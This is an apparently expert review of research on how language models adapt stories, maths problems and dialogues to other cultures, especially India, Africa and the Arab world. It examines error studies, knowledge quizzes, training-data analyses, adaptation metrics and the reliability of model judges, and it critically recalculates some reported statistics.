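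This is mildly encouraging for someone adapting a story, since a more detailed request might produce a different plot. But a request that specifies only the nationality will probably produce the model's usual plot in a local setting.

### The same lesson in a different story

The plots did change in a study of proverbs, which seems at first to contradict all this. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four open models (Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3) write short stories based on 414 proverbs. Each model worked once from the original English or Arabic proverb and once from a version in another of 15 languages. Together, the models produced about 13,000 stories.

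The two stories for a proverb usually had the same lesson but often different people and settings.

| Proverb | Story from the original | Story from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| More haste, less speed (English) | Someone rushes to a job interview, makes mistakes and fails | A café worker stays calm under pressure and succeeds |
| The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on (Arabic) | Ahmed's caravan completes a hard journey through the desert | A romance writer keeps working despite distractions (from the German) |
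| Ignorance is bliss (English) | The founder of an AI company discovers hidden risks in its product | A traditional artist learns new techniques and develops a style |

Alshaalan and colleagues measured the change in meaning as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two stories. A language model turns each story into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the similarity is close to 1 if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The change was modest for all four models. Alshaalan and colleagues conclude that models keep the lesson of a proverb and rebuild the story around it.

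In 96% of 500 pairs, the stories differed in who acts and who is acted on, and in 69% power shifted from one character to another. But Alshaalan and colleagues chose those pairs partly because they showed such changes, so the percentages are weak evidence about the other pairs. Their main results also don't compare two stories from the same prompt, and a second request about "More haste, less speed" in English might also have produced a café worker.

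It is also unclear whether the changes are cultural. A romance writer isn't a particularly German character. He may have appeared because German readers associate caravans with foreign deserts, or just by chance. No German reader judged whether the adapted story was a better fit.

The contradiction with the other studies is therefore smaller than it seems. Bhatt and colleagues kept the language and topic fixed, changed the nationality, and found that the wording stayed much the same. Alshaalan and colleagues changed the language and the proverb's imagery, and found that the people and events changed too. Models can vary a plot, but that doesn't necessarily make it more suitable for anyone.

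The stable lesson is also weaker evidence than it might appear, because the proverb was the prompt and a model that kept its lesson was just following instructions. A test of whether values change with the culture has to let the model choose the lesson.

### What people and models learn from a story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had models interpret stories instead of writing them. They used summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and machine-translated each summary into the other 13 languages. Three people per language wrote down the moral of each story, for a total of 588 human morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task and were told to answer as a native speaker from the country.

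The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini varied much less between languages than the human ones. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Both models' morals also tended to express widely shared values, such as security and kindness to others, and seldom mentioned power or pleasure. Morals from two of the smaller models varied more than the human ones but matched them poorly, so Wu and Piper attributed the extra variation to lower quality.

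The morals people wrote varied little by country, so the models had little cultural difference to erase. Morals by people from different countries had an average similarity of 0.42. For people from the same country, the figure was only 0.011 higher, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.054). Two readers in Poland disagreed about a story almost as much as a reader in Poland and one in Brazil. The models mainly lacked the variety found among individuals, whatever their country. D K and Hatzel, who did not study nationality, found a similar lack of variety in plots.

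Human stories may have much in common too. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study of 2,697 folk tales from 55 countries, which found that their moral foundations were broadly consistent. If folk tales from Norway and Ghana both praise loyalty, then two model-written stories that both praise it aren't necessarily a failure of localization. The stories may still differ in what loyalty requires and who has to sacrifice for it, and neither comparing phrases nor listing values would show that.

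Readers don't seem to mind the sameness, at least when they see one moral at a time. Wu and Piper asked people in the 14 language groups to choose between pairs of morals, and collected more than 2,100 choices. When people had written both morals, readers slightly preferred those from their own culture. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. A teacher who asks for a single story may therefore be satisfied with it, and only someone who compares the stories for many countries will notice how alike they are.

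### What does change with the country

Some differences go beyond names. Rettberg and Wigers found that the Palestinian stories differed noticeably from the rest. In one, soldiers with batons surround a group of young men among the olive trees, and the villagers respond with marches, tree-planting and a festival. This follows the usual plot, except that the soldiers come back and the story has no real resolution. In the Israeli stories, the opponent is more often a property developer or a group of masked individuals, and friendship between neighbours overcomes the tension. The American stories have no supernatural elements, while the Norwegian ones are full of spirits.

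Themes can also change in a stereotyped way. In one study cited in the same survey, model-written stories about non-Western children disproportionately emphasized cultural heritage and family. This changes what the story is about, so it goes deeper than replacing a sandwich with a samosa. It could still be a bad adaptation, because children in Accra or Kochi also have adventures unrelated to their heritage.

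Naming something more specific than a country may help. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. For both models and all three traditions, the stories were on average closer to authentic texts from the requested tradition than to those from the other two. Claude's Bengali stories, for example, had a similarity of 0.55 to real Bengali tales and 0.44 to the other texts.

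Rathore nevertheless argues that the models partly merge the traditions, because their stories for different traditions were also fairly similar to one another (0.52 to 0.66). There were only 54 stories, and names such as Pabuji and Marwar appear in both the prompts and the authentic texts, so it is hard to tell how much of the match comes from the narrative. Masking those names before comparing the stories would be a simple way to find out.

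His other result, that prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced stories less like the authentic ones, may come from the measurement. The program that compared the texts works mainly in English, and the authentic texts were English translations, so a faithful story in Bengali could have scored badly just because of its language.

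## Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

A model that writes a story with chicken served at an Onam feast may have no information about the feast, or it may say when asked that the meal is vegetarian and still put chicken in the story. The difference matters for improving adaptations because missing knowledge has to come from new training data or a fuller prompt, while unused knowledge only has to be elicited. The most direct evidence comes from *TALES*, for which Bhagat and colleagues asked people across India to mark errors in stories that models had written from scratch, then tested the models on the same points.

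### Seven ways to get a place wrong

Bhagat and colleagues first asked 24 people to comment on stories that GPT-4 had written in English about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in their home regions. Nine of them, from an Indian academic institution, discussed the stories in groups of three, arranged by region, and the other 15 commented individually. The readers highlighted whatever seemed inaccurate or misrepresentative and explained why, and the researchers sorted their comments into seven categories.

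| Category | What the story contained | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a Maharashtrian ornament | Only the bride and groom wear it |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | The family would have to be extraordinarily rich |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people there prefer tea |
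| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli*, the general Indian word for floor art | The Bengali kind is called *alpana* |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert at the city's edge |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | The narrator calls an aunt *Phuphaji* | The word means an aunt's husband |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas | A priest with that name would be at a church |

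Most of these objections concern the top of Katan's iceberg. Unlikely scenarios can go deeper, and a reader in Kochi could use that category for the mother who tells her daughter "it's your life". Clichés differ from the rest because they may be true, and plenty of South Indians do drink filter coffee. Participants complained that the stories relied on things outsiders already associate with a region, and one said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

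### What 108 readers marked

For the main study, 108 people from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages each read five stories about a place they knew well. Six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote these 540 stories, in English and 13 Indian languages. Prompt topics included a visit to a local market, a wedding, and a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire.

The readers made 2,925 marks. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories and 5.42 per story on average, or about one in every five sentences.

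Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, for which models have a moderate amount of training text, had 56% more marked errors than the English stories. Stories in nine languages with less training text, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many as the English ones. Linguistic errors made up most of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group of languages and 0.4 in the second. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this fall to the stories in those languages mentioning fewer dishes, clothes and customs that a model could get wrong.

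The size of the place mattered less, though stories about towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more mark each than stories about cities of over a million. Cultural and factual errors increased most, while logical errors followed no consistent pattern. This is some evidence that models lack the knowledge, since we would expect these results if they had less information about small places.

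The study has no baseline of human-written stories, so the 88% isn't evidence that models misrepresent India more often than human writers do. The instructions also encouraged marking by telling readers that AI systems had written the stories, inviting comments on anything weird or out of place, and explaining that not every mark had to be an error. Readers with those instructions might well find clichés in stories by local novelists too. Each story had only one reader, so the study doesn't measure how often two people from the same place would mark the same phrase. Comparisons between languages and places are safer, because all the readers followed the same instructions.

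### From errors to quiz questions

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant facts, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marks into questions. A GPT model drafted a question from each marked phrase and the reader's comment, and 61 people checked the drafts, rewriting or discarding the bad ones. In one story, for example, a statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, stood on the Polo Ground. The reader objected that it is at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the resulting question was where in Manipur the statue is.

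The final set has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. On average, the six models correctly answered 76.9% of the English questions and 59.8% of the Indian-language questions. The two sets contain different questions, so language may not explain the whole difference. Bhagat and colleagues infer that a lack of knowledge can't account for most of the errors, and that models probably fail to apply what they know when they write open-ended stories.

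Most of the questions each model answered came from other models' stories, so its score on questions about its own errors is a fairer test. The average scores on these questions are almost the same as on the full set, at about 76% and 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on its own errors in English, scoring 78.0% compared with 86.3% on the full English set. It may have made more of its mistakes where its knowledge was weaker.

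Guessing also raises the scores. About 43% of the English questions and 28% of the others were true-or-false or multiple-choice. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, then

*k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

where *k* is the share of answers it knows, *s* is its score and *g* is the score from guessing alone. Assuming three options per multiple-choice question, *g* is about 17% in English and 12% in the Indian languages. The share known then drops to about 72% and 54%. The inference about "most" errors still holds in English, but only narrowly in the Indian languages.

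A quiz question can also give away part of the answer. In one story, *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, was served at a wedding. The quiz asked which of three dishes from the state of Odisha people typically don't serve at wedding feasts. That wording reveals that one of the three is wrong for a wedding, a hint the model didn't have when it wrote the scene.

Some prompting of this kind doesn't weaken the argument. A model that answers correctly when asked had the fact and didn't use it, as Bhagat and colleagues propose. Prompting is a problem when the wording lets a model recognise an answer it could not have recalled. Recognition can't explain the whole score, because more than half of the questions ask for a single word and offer no options. Other questions hardly test knowledge of India, such as one asking which of two sentences contains a cliché. More than 40% of the marks have no question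 in the final set, and these may include the problems that are hardest to state as facts.

The models that knew more also tended to make fewer mistakes:

| Model | Marks per story | Culture-specific items per story | Items misrepresented | Quiz, English | Quiz, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 69.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 72.2% | 57.6% |
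| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 72.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 86.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 82.2% | 66.1% |

Llama got the fewest marks partly because it mentioned the fewest local things. Gemini mentioned almost twice as many and got a much smaller share of them wrong. The close link between mentioning more local things and getting a smaller share wrong suggests that knowledge affects the errors. But with only six models, the link could reflect general ability, since a better model may both know more and write more carefully.

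### How much can a multiple-choice question hide?

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 59 questions about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. Each question was asked both as multiple choice with four options and as a request to explain the answer in two to four sentences. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%.

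Part of the gap between the multiple-choice and explanation scores comes from wrong options that are easy to reject. One question asks about a proverb on sharing within the extended family, and in one wrong option the proverb demands equal individual portions for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Explaining a custom is also harder than picking an answer, and the explanation scores depend on one linguist's judgment. But that linguist classed 93% of the answers to the English questions as mainly invented rather than just incomplete.

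Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. Bhagat and colleagues saw a similar contrast between good answers and bad free writing, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Both could be right about their own cases, because models have probably seen much more text about India than about the Igbo. Either way, a high quiz score is weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also does well without answer choices.

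### Knowledge that stays unused

The clearest test of unused knowledge involves facts that a model almost certainly has. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) used units of measurement in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. For example, if a user in one of their simulated chats mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retailer, and then asks what temperature a picture shows, the model should answer in Celsius.

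The tests covered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two, but the models chose that country's units much less often. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models closed the gap and the smaller ones closed part of it. Knowing the country and its units was evidently not enough for a model to use the right units.

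Units are much simpler than manners at a feast, because each country has a standard and there are few to choose from. The experiment shows that models can fail to use knowledge they have, but not that this causes most errors in stories. Alshaalan and colleagues mention earlier research closer to that case, in which models wrote culturally inappropriate endings even when the prompt and the story contained the cultural content, so missing information can't fully explain those failures.

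Models can also fail to use what they know about a culture when only the language of the request indicates it. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but it gave the correct local answer, green, when the question was about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call this the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They compared English questions that stated the user's country with questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali that didn't. Most of the models, which dated from 2024, gave the local answer at least ten percentage points more often when the question stated the country. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. This gap can't explain the errors in *TALES*, because every prompt there named the place.

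Language may also explain some of the low quiz scores in a different way, since a model may express less of its knowledge in the local language than in English. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o produce statements about everyday life in five countries, in English and in the local language. Raters judged 56.9% of the English statements about Egypt to be specific to the country, but only 13.4% of the Arabic ones. The English statements also did better for China and Japan, though the gap was smaller, and there was almost no difference for Indonesia. GPT-4o therefore had knowledge of Egypt that it seldom expressed in Arabic. A model that fails a question in Odia might likewise answer it correctly in English.

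English isn't always the better language to ask in, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained Igbo customs better when asked in Igbo, averaging 0.78 out of 2 compared with 0.24 in English.

Tonga and colleagues also gave the extracted statements to smaller models, which then wrote better stories. This improvement can't show whether the smaller models had lacked the knowledge or failed to retrieve it.

### Is the culture in the training data?

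In *The Culture Funnel: You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) object that attempts to bring out a model's cultural knowledge assume the model has it. To see how much culture models encounter during training, they used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. Four of these datasets represent successive stages of training, from general web text to worked examples of reasoning.

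| Stage of training | Dataset | Examples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | CulturaX | 65% |
| Learning to follow instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Learning which answers people prefer | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Learning to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues attribute the drop to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the later stages. They warn that a model may lose cultural knowledge during these stages, but say they don't know how much it forgets.

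Models' errors about India seem unlikely to come from a shortage of text about the country as a whole. India is the most common location in the cultural content of both datasets for which the paper ranks places, CulturaX and Dolci. The CulturaX sample probably exaggerates India's prominence, because it aimed for the same number of documents in every language except English, and India has many languages. A shortage of text about a particular town in Manipur is much more plausible, and would fit the extra errors in stories about small places.

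The kind of cultural content in training data may matter more than the amount. Most of it is facts and general references, such as foods and holidays, and less of it covers how people treat one another. Sahu and colleagues suggest that this helps models more with trivia than with social norms. A model trained on such text might know that worshippers offer hibiscus to the goddess Kali, an example question in *TALES*, and still get the behaviour around worship wrong. In one of the stories, a host leads a visitor straight into the family's prayer room. The reader objected that nobody goes in, or takes a guest in, without cleansing first. Quizzes can easily miss this kind of gap, because a writer has to know many such rules that nobody has thought to ask about.

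A training experiment by Sahu and colleagues gives some support to both explanations. They trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, further on only the cultural examples from a general dataset. Its score on a test of social norms rose by just 0.2 points, and its score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by 0.8. They separately trained the base version on the whole dataset, with and without labels for attributes such as culture, topic and place. The labels raised the norms score by 8 points and lowered the knowledge score by 1. Since the labels added no new texts, the model apparently learned to make better use of the same material.

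More cultural data may therefore help less than hoped, at least if it is filtered from an existing dataset. It is also hard to predict which data will help. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, trained three small models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets. No single property they measured, such as variety of wording, predicted cultural performance across all the models and languages.

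### When the default answer is American

A model can also know the local answer and still give an American one. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming a country. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies. Some of this is coincidence, because the drinking age in Indonesia is also 21. The researchers therefore subtract the share of local answers that happen to match the American one:

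US bias = 50% − 26% = 24 percentage points

This overstates the damage, because in 17.5% of replies the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the US constitution. Questions about leisure and culture, which are closest to the content of stories, had a US bias of only 7 points. On these questions, the models instead favoured the most populous countries among those that share a language. The same bias towards larger populations within India could explain why a model would write *rangoli* for *alpana*.

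Naming the country helps, but some American answers remain. Among the more accurate models, those that made fewer mistakes tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes, so missing knowledge isn't the only reason models default to American answers. Adaptation prompts may strengthen this default because they usually contain an American text.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, to test whether later training narrows what a model offers. On factual questions, the tuned versions added American answers more often, but they also listed more valid answers per question and spread them more evenly among the countries that share a language. A story leaves less room for alternatives, since a wedding scene can't list the customs of five countries. The recurring plots in model-written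 stories suggest some narrowing, but the studies that found them can't show which stage of training is responsible.

### What the prompt left out

Some of the clichés may come from the prompts themselves. The prompts in *TALES* gave a place and a topic, and several asked for local colour. One asked for a school celebration that would highlight the culture through clothing, food and music, and another for a wedding whose events "uniquely reflect the local and cultural traditions". A model that responds with jasmine and silk is doing roughly what the prompt asked. Bhagat and colleagues deliberately left out further detail to see what the models would supply, and they accept that a more detailed prompt might change the proportion of errors.

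Naming a country can bring out a model's clichés about the place as well as its knowledge of it. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. With the sentence, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, a difference close to the margin of error. A model judge also rated the stories written with the sentence as more stereotyped.

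To separate these causes, researchers would have to trace individual errors further than any of these studies did. For the story that serves chicken at Onam, they could first ask the model what people eat at the feast, without offering any options. If it can't answer, it lacks the knowledge. If it can, they could ask it to check its story, and then give it the fact and have it rewrite the scene. A model that removes the chicken only when told to check had the knowledge and didn't use it. If it removes the chicken but still has the family take turns giving thanks, knowing what people eat wasn't enough to adapt the scene.

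## Can scores and raters tell shallow from deep?

A person or a program has to notice a mistake, such as chicken at an Onam feast, before anyone can trace it. Sahoo and colleagues assessed the same seven models in four ways, which helps show how well this works. They compared the models' replacements with their own list of Indian items, asked two model judges and five people for ratings, and checked a few adaptations by hand. The results conflict, since the model that scored best against the list got the worst ratings from people.

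### Four assessments of seven models

The models, small open ones from 2023 and 2024, adapted the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K for readers in India. GSM8K is the collection of American arithmetic problems that Suchdev and Lovato also used. The models' instructions were to replace foreign names with common Indian ones, move foreign places to India, and convert dollars to rupees at 83 to the dollar. They were to change foods only where this made sense, add festivals only where the meaning allowed it, and leave the arithmetic unchanged. Each model also had to list its replacements.

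The adaptation score is the share of those replacements that match an entry in the list, exactly or closely. For close matches, a program calculates

similarity = 100 × 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of letters that match and *T* is the total number of letters in both words. "Parathas" and "paratha" have seven matching letters and 15 letters in total, so their similarity is 93. Anything from 80 upwards counts.

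The two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were also among the seven models tested. They rated cultural relevance from 0 to 5. Five people from different parts of India rated 50 adaptations per model on the same scale.

| Model | Exact matches with the list | Llama judge | Mistral judge | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.605 | 3.18 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.479 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 2.53 |
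| Llama 2 7B | 0.855 | 3.07 | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.563 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 2.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.635 | 3.40 | 3.17 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.672 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.933 | 2.71 | 3.21 | 0.75 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.81 instead of 0.933 for Llama 3.2 1B, but the order of the models is the same.)

Sahoo and colleagues don't report how closely the list agrees with people, but their averages are enough to calculate a rank correlation here. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

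ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 92) / (7 × 48) = −0.64

A value of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order, so the negative value here means that models that matched the list better tended to get worse ratings from people. But seven models are too few to be confident of this. Two unrelated rankings of seven would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven, and without Llama 3.2 1B the figure is only −0.43. The same calculation gives 0.36 for close matches, 0.32 for the Llama judge and 0.50 for the Mistral judge, none of which is clearly different from chance. A high exact-match score therefore does not indicate a good adaptation, and may even indicate a worse one.

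### How a poor adaptation gets a good score

Names are the most likely explanation. The list includes 608 names, the prompt asked for Indian names, and most arithmetic problems are about a named person, so a model can get full marks by changing Billy to Babu.

Names may also explain part of the difference between this list and older ones. CANDLE, an earlier collection, had 519 Indian items after cleaning, all of them clothes, drinks, foods, rituals or traditions. Llama 2 7B scored 0.03 with CANDLE and 0.86 with the new list. Sahoo and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that their list covers Indian culture better. It probably does, since it has 17 categories, but much of the gap could come from names alone. Scoring the names separately would show how much of the gap they explain.

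One of the arithmetic problems shows the difficulty. In the original, Billy sells DVDs and has eight customers on Tuesday. The first two adaptations below are real, and the third is a constructed example of a deeper adaptation. The scores assume that Babu, Rohan and Diwali are on the list and that CDs and clay lamps aren't.

| Adaptation | Replacements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Babu sells DVDs on Tuesday (Gemma 2 9B) | Babu | 1/1 = 1 |
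| Rohan sells CDs on Diwali (Llama 3.1 8B) | Rohan, CDs, Diwali | 2/3 |
| Rohan sells clay lamps on the eve of Diwali (constructed) | Rohan, clay lamps, Diwali | 2/3 |

People light clay lamps at Diwali, so only the constructed version gives Rohan's customers a reason to come that day. Yet it scores no better than the version with the CDs and worse than the version that changed a single name. Even if clay lamps were on the list, it would only match the score of the name change.

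The score can also be high for nonsense. The raters' instructions include an adaptation in which rose bushes become "gulab jamun plants", each bearing 25 gulab jamuns with eight thorns apiece. *Gulab* means rose, but a gulab jamun is a sweet. This adaptation gets 1 out of 5 on the raters' scale, but would presumably get full credit if checked against a list of Indian foods.

It is less clear how Llama 3.2 1B matched the list so often when its adaptations were so poor. Its average rating of 0.75 means that raters mostly saw no adaptation or an absurd one. The matching score depends on the replacements a model reports, so the model may have changed little and reported a few good names. It may also have copied from the sample answer in the prompt, which lists Ramesh and parathas as replacements. A model this small might repeat them whatever the problem.

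Sahoo and colleagues found that the score separates every pair of models by a statistically significant margin, and they count this in its favour. But a measure can separate models reliably and still rank them wrongly. The score also varies a lot with the type of text. Gemma 2 2B got 0.635 on the arithmetic problems, 0.098 on 100 everyday dialogues and 0.667 on 100 short stories. Nobody rated the dialogues or stories, so it is unclear whether its dialogues were really that much worse.

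The list is better suited to showing which parts of India the models draw on, because each entry belongs to a state or territory. The foods that Gemma 2 2B chose came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the north-east. A rater who sees one problem at a time could not notice this pattern.

### A check for depth

To look for deeper adaptation, Sahoo and colleagues read some of the texts themselves and marked each one on its proper nouns, event, scenario and aboutness. In their view, a deeply adapted story includes the activities that go with its event. A story about Durga Puja, for example, would mean more to Bengalis if the characters went from one temporary shrine to another, as people in Bengal do during the festival. The CD seller story passes on proper nouns and event, for his name and Diwali, but fails on scenario and aboutness because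 selling CDs has no meaningful connection to the festival.

They publish six such verdicts, for three models' adaptations of two problems. All six pass on proper nouns and five pass on the event. None passes on scenario or aboutness, so the examples don't show how those two differ or what a pass would look like. The mark for the event is generous. Mistral 7B wrote that Ram sells DVDs on "Tuesdays (Til-lakshadhi)", which passes although "Til-lakshadhi" doesn't seem to be the name of any festival.

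The other problem is about fruit roll-ups, a sweet that comes as a rolled-up sheet. Beatrice's sheet is two roll-ups wide and 24 long, and Marcell's is three wide and 14 long, so they eat 45 on average. Llama 3.1 8B turned the roll-ups into jam-filled parathas, which the children still unroll. Mistral 7B chose jalebis, which are fried spirals, and changed "two roll-ups wide" to "twice as wide". A pupil who takes this to mean twice the other child's width gets an average of 93. The changed wording is a serious mistake in a maths problem, but none of the four marks covers it.

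The verdict on Babu, who sells DVDs on Tuesday, also seems too harsh. His version fails on everything except the name, but nothing about a shop with eight customers is particularly American, so the problem may need no deeper change. Rohan's version gets more marks, even though the festival makes it odder, because a reader now expects goods that people buy for Diwali. The models had also been told to preserve the meaning and to add festivals only where they fitted, so a model that left the shop alone was following its instructions.

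Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed depth in only a few examples and that studying aboutness properly would take many people from the culture. They also don't say how many texts they read or how they chose these six examples. The human ratings are better evidence that the adaptations were shallow. A rating of 2 means the model replaced only proper nouns, a 3 means it also changed some of the context, and no model averaged more than 2.68.

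### When do model judges agree with people?

Both judges in that study scored every model higher than people did. The gap was smallest for the model that people rated highest (about half a point) and largest for the one they rated lowest (2.0 and 2.5 points). The Mistral judge hardly distinguished between the models, with averages all between 3.17 and 3.35. A similar pattern appears in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), where a judge's scores differed more from people's for Qwen3 8B, the weakest of three translators, than for GPT-5.

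Sahoo and colleagues suspect that judges overvalue simple name changes. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a sample answer with a score of 5 for cultural relevance and a comment calling the text "deeply integrated with Indian culture". Favouritism is another possible explanation, since both judges ranked Mistral 7B first while people ranked it fourth. But the Llama judge had no obvious reason to favour Mistral.

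A larger judge did better in the *Friends* study. Singh and colleagues had three Indian raters score 100 of the adapted dialogues, then used Kendall's τ to compare their average scores with those from Mixtral 8x7B. To calculate τ, count the pairs of dialogues that the raters and the model put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.60 means the raters and the model ordered 80% of the pairs the same way.

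| Criterion | Kendall's τ between judge and raters |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.63 |
| Localization | 0.60 |
| Stereotyping | 0.47 |
| Content preservation | 0.39 |
| Offensiveness | 1.00 |

The perfect correlation for offensiveness is weak evidence of agreement, because nearly every dialogue got the lowest possible score and the result may depend on one or two exceptions. Agreement is weakest on content preservation, which should show what is lost in localization. All 100 dialogues came from Llama-2 70B, which localized the least, so the study did not check how the judge scored more heavily adapted dialogues. The correlation also compares only rankings, so a judge that scored every dialogue one point too high could still have a τ of 1.

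Newer judges are stronger, but they still seem better at judging language than at judging how well a text fits its audience. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations written for particular audiences. Its scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.80 for translation quality and 0.67 for audience fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, did no better on audience fit (0.63).

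Detailed criteria help a judge agree with human raters. *CURE* (2025), a test of how models reason about social norms, gave its judge separate criteria, such as how specific an answer is about a subgroup. The judge's scores correlated with those of trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81. The most common causes of the largest disagreements (78 of 400 cases) were fine distinctions between subgroups (38%) and conflicts of norms in which the judge missed an unstated priority (32%). A judge with these weaknesses could easily miss why "it's your life" is wrong for a particular Kerala family.

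Judges have trouble with unexpected answers even when a task has right and wrong ones. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of around 0.8) on whether a model had solved a riddle. But they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. This weakness could matter more for adaptations, which have no single correct version. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so agreement between judges, which Yuan and colleagues report as a check on their translation scores, is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

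### One excellent judge among the memes?

*Beyond Translation*, the study of memes rewritten between Chinese and American culture, reports the highest agreement. Scores from Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.926 with those of three bilingual raters. The other five judges averaged 0.33 at most, and two averaged slightly below zero. If this is right, judges can range from excellent to useless on the same task, and the only way to tell which are good is to compare their scores with people's.

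There is reason to doubt the 0.926, however. If two raters both agree closely with the same judge, they must also agree fairly closely with each other. Two correlations *a* and *b* with the judge imply that the raters' correlation with each other is at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The reported values for the first two raters are 0.921 and 0.964, so the correlation between their scores should be at least 0.78, but the paper gives 0.72. For the first and third raters, the minimum is 0.65 and the paper gives 0.58. These figures can't all be correct if they refer to the same scores for the same memes. The text and the results table also differ on which direction of adaptation people preferred. The finding that most of the judges failed doesn't depend on these figures, but the success of Qwen-VL-Max needs a second study.

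### The same judge in five communities

The most recent comparison suggests that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the culture. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, from 0 to 100. Seven models had written the stories from scratch rather than adapting existing ones. Five judges, including GPT-5.5, then scored the same stories with the same instructions. The paper reports agreement among the community raters as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if they all give the same scores.

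| Community | Agreement among insiders | Correlation between judges and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

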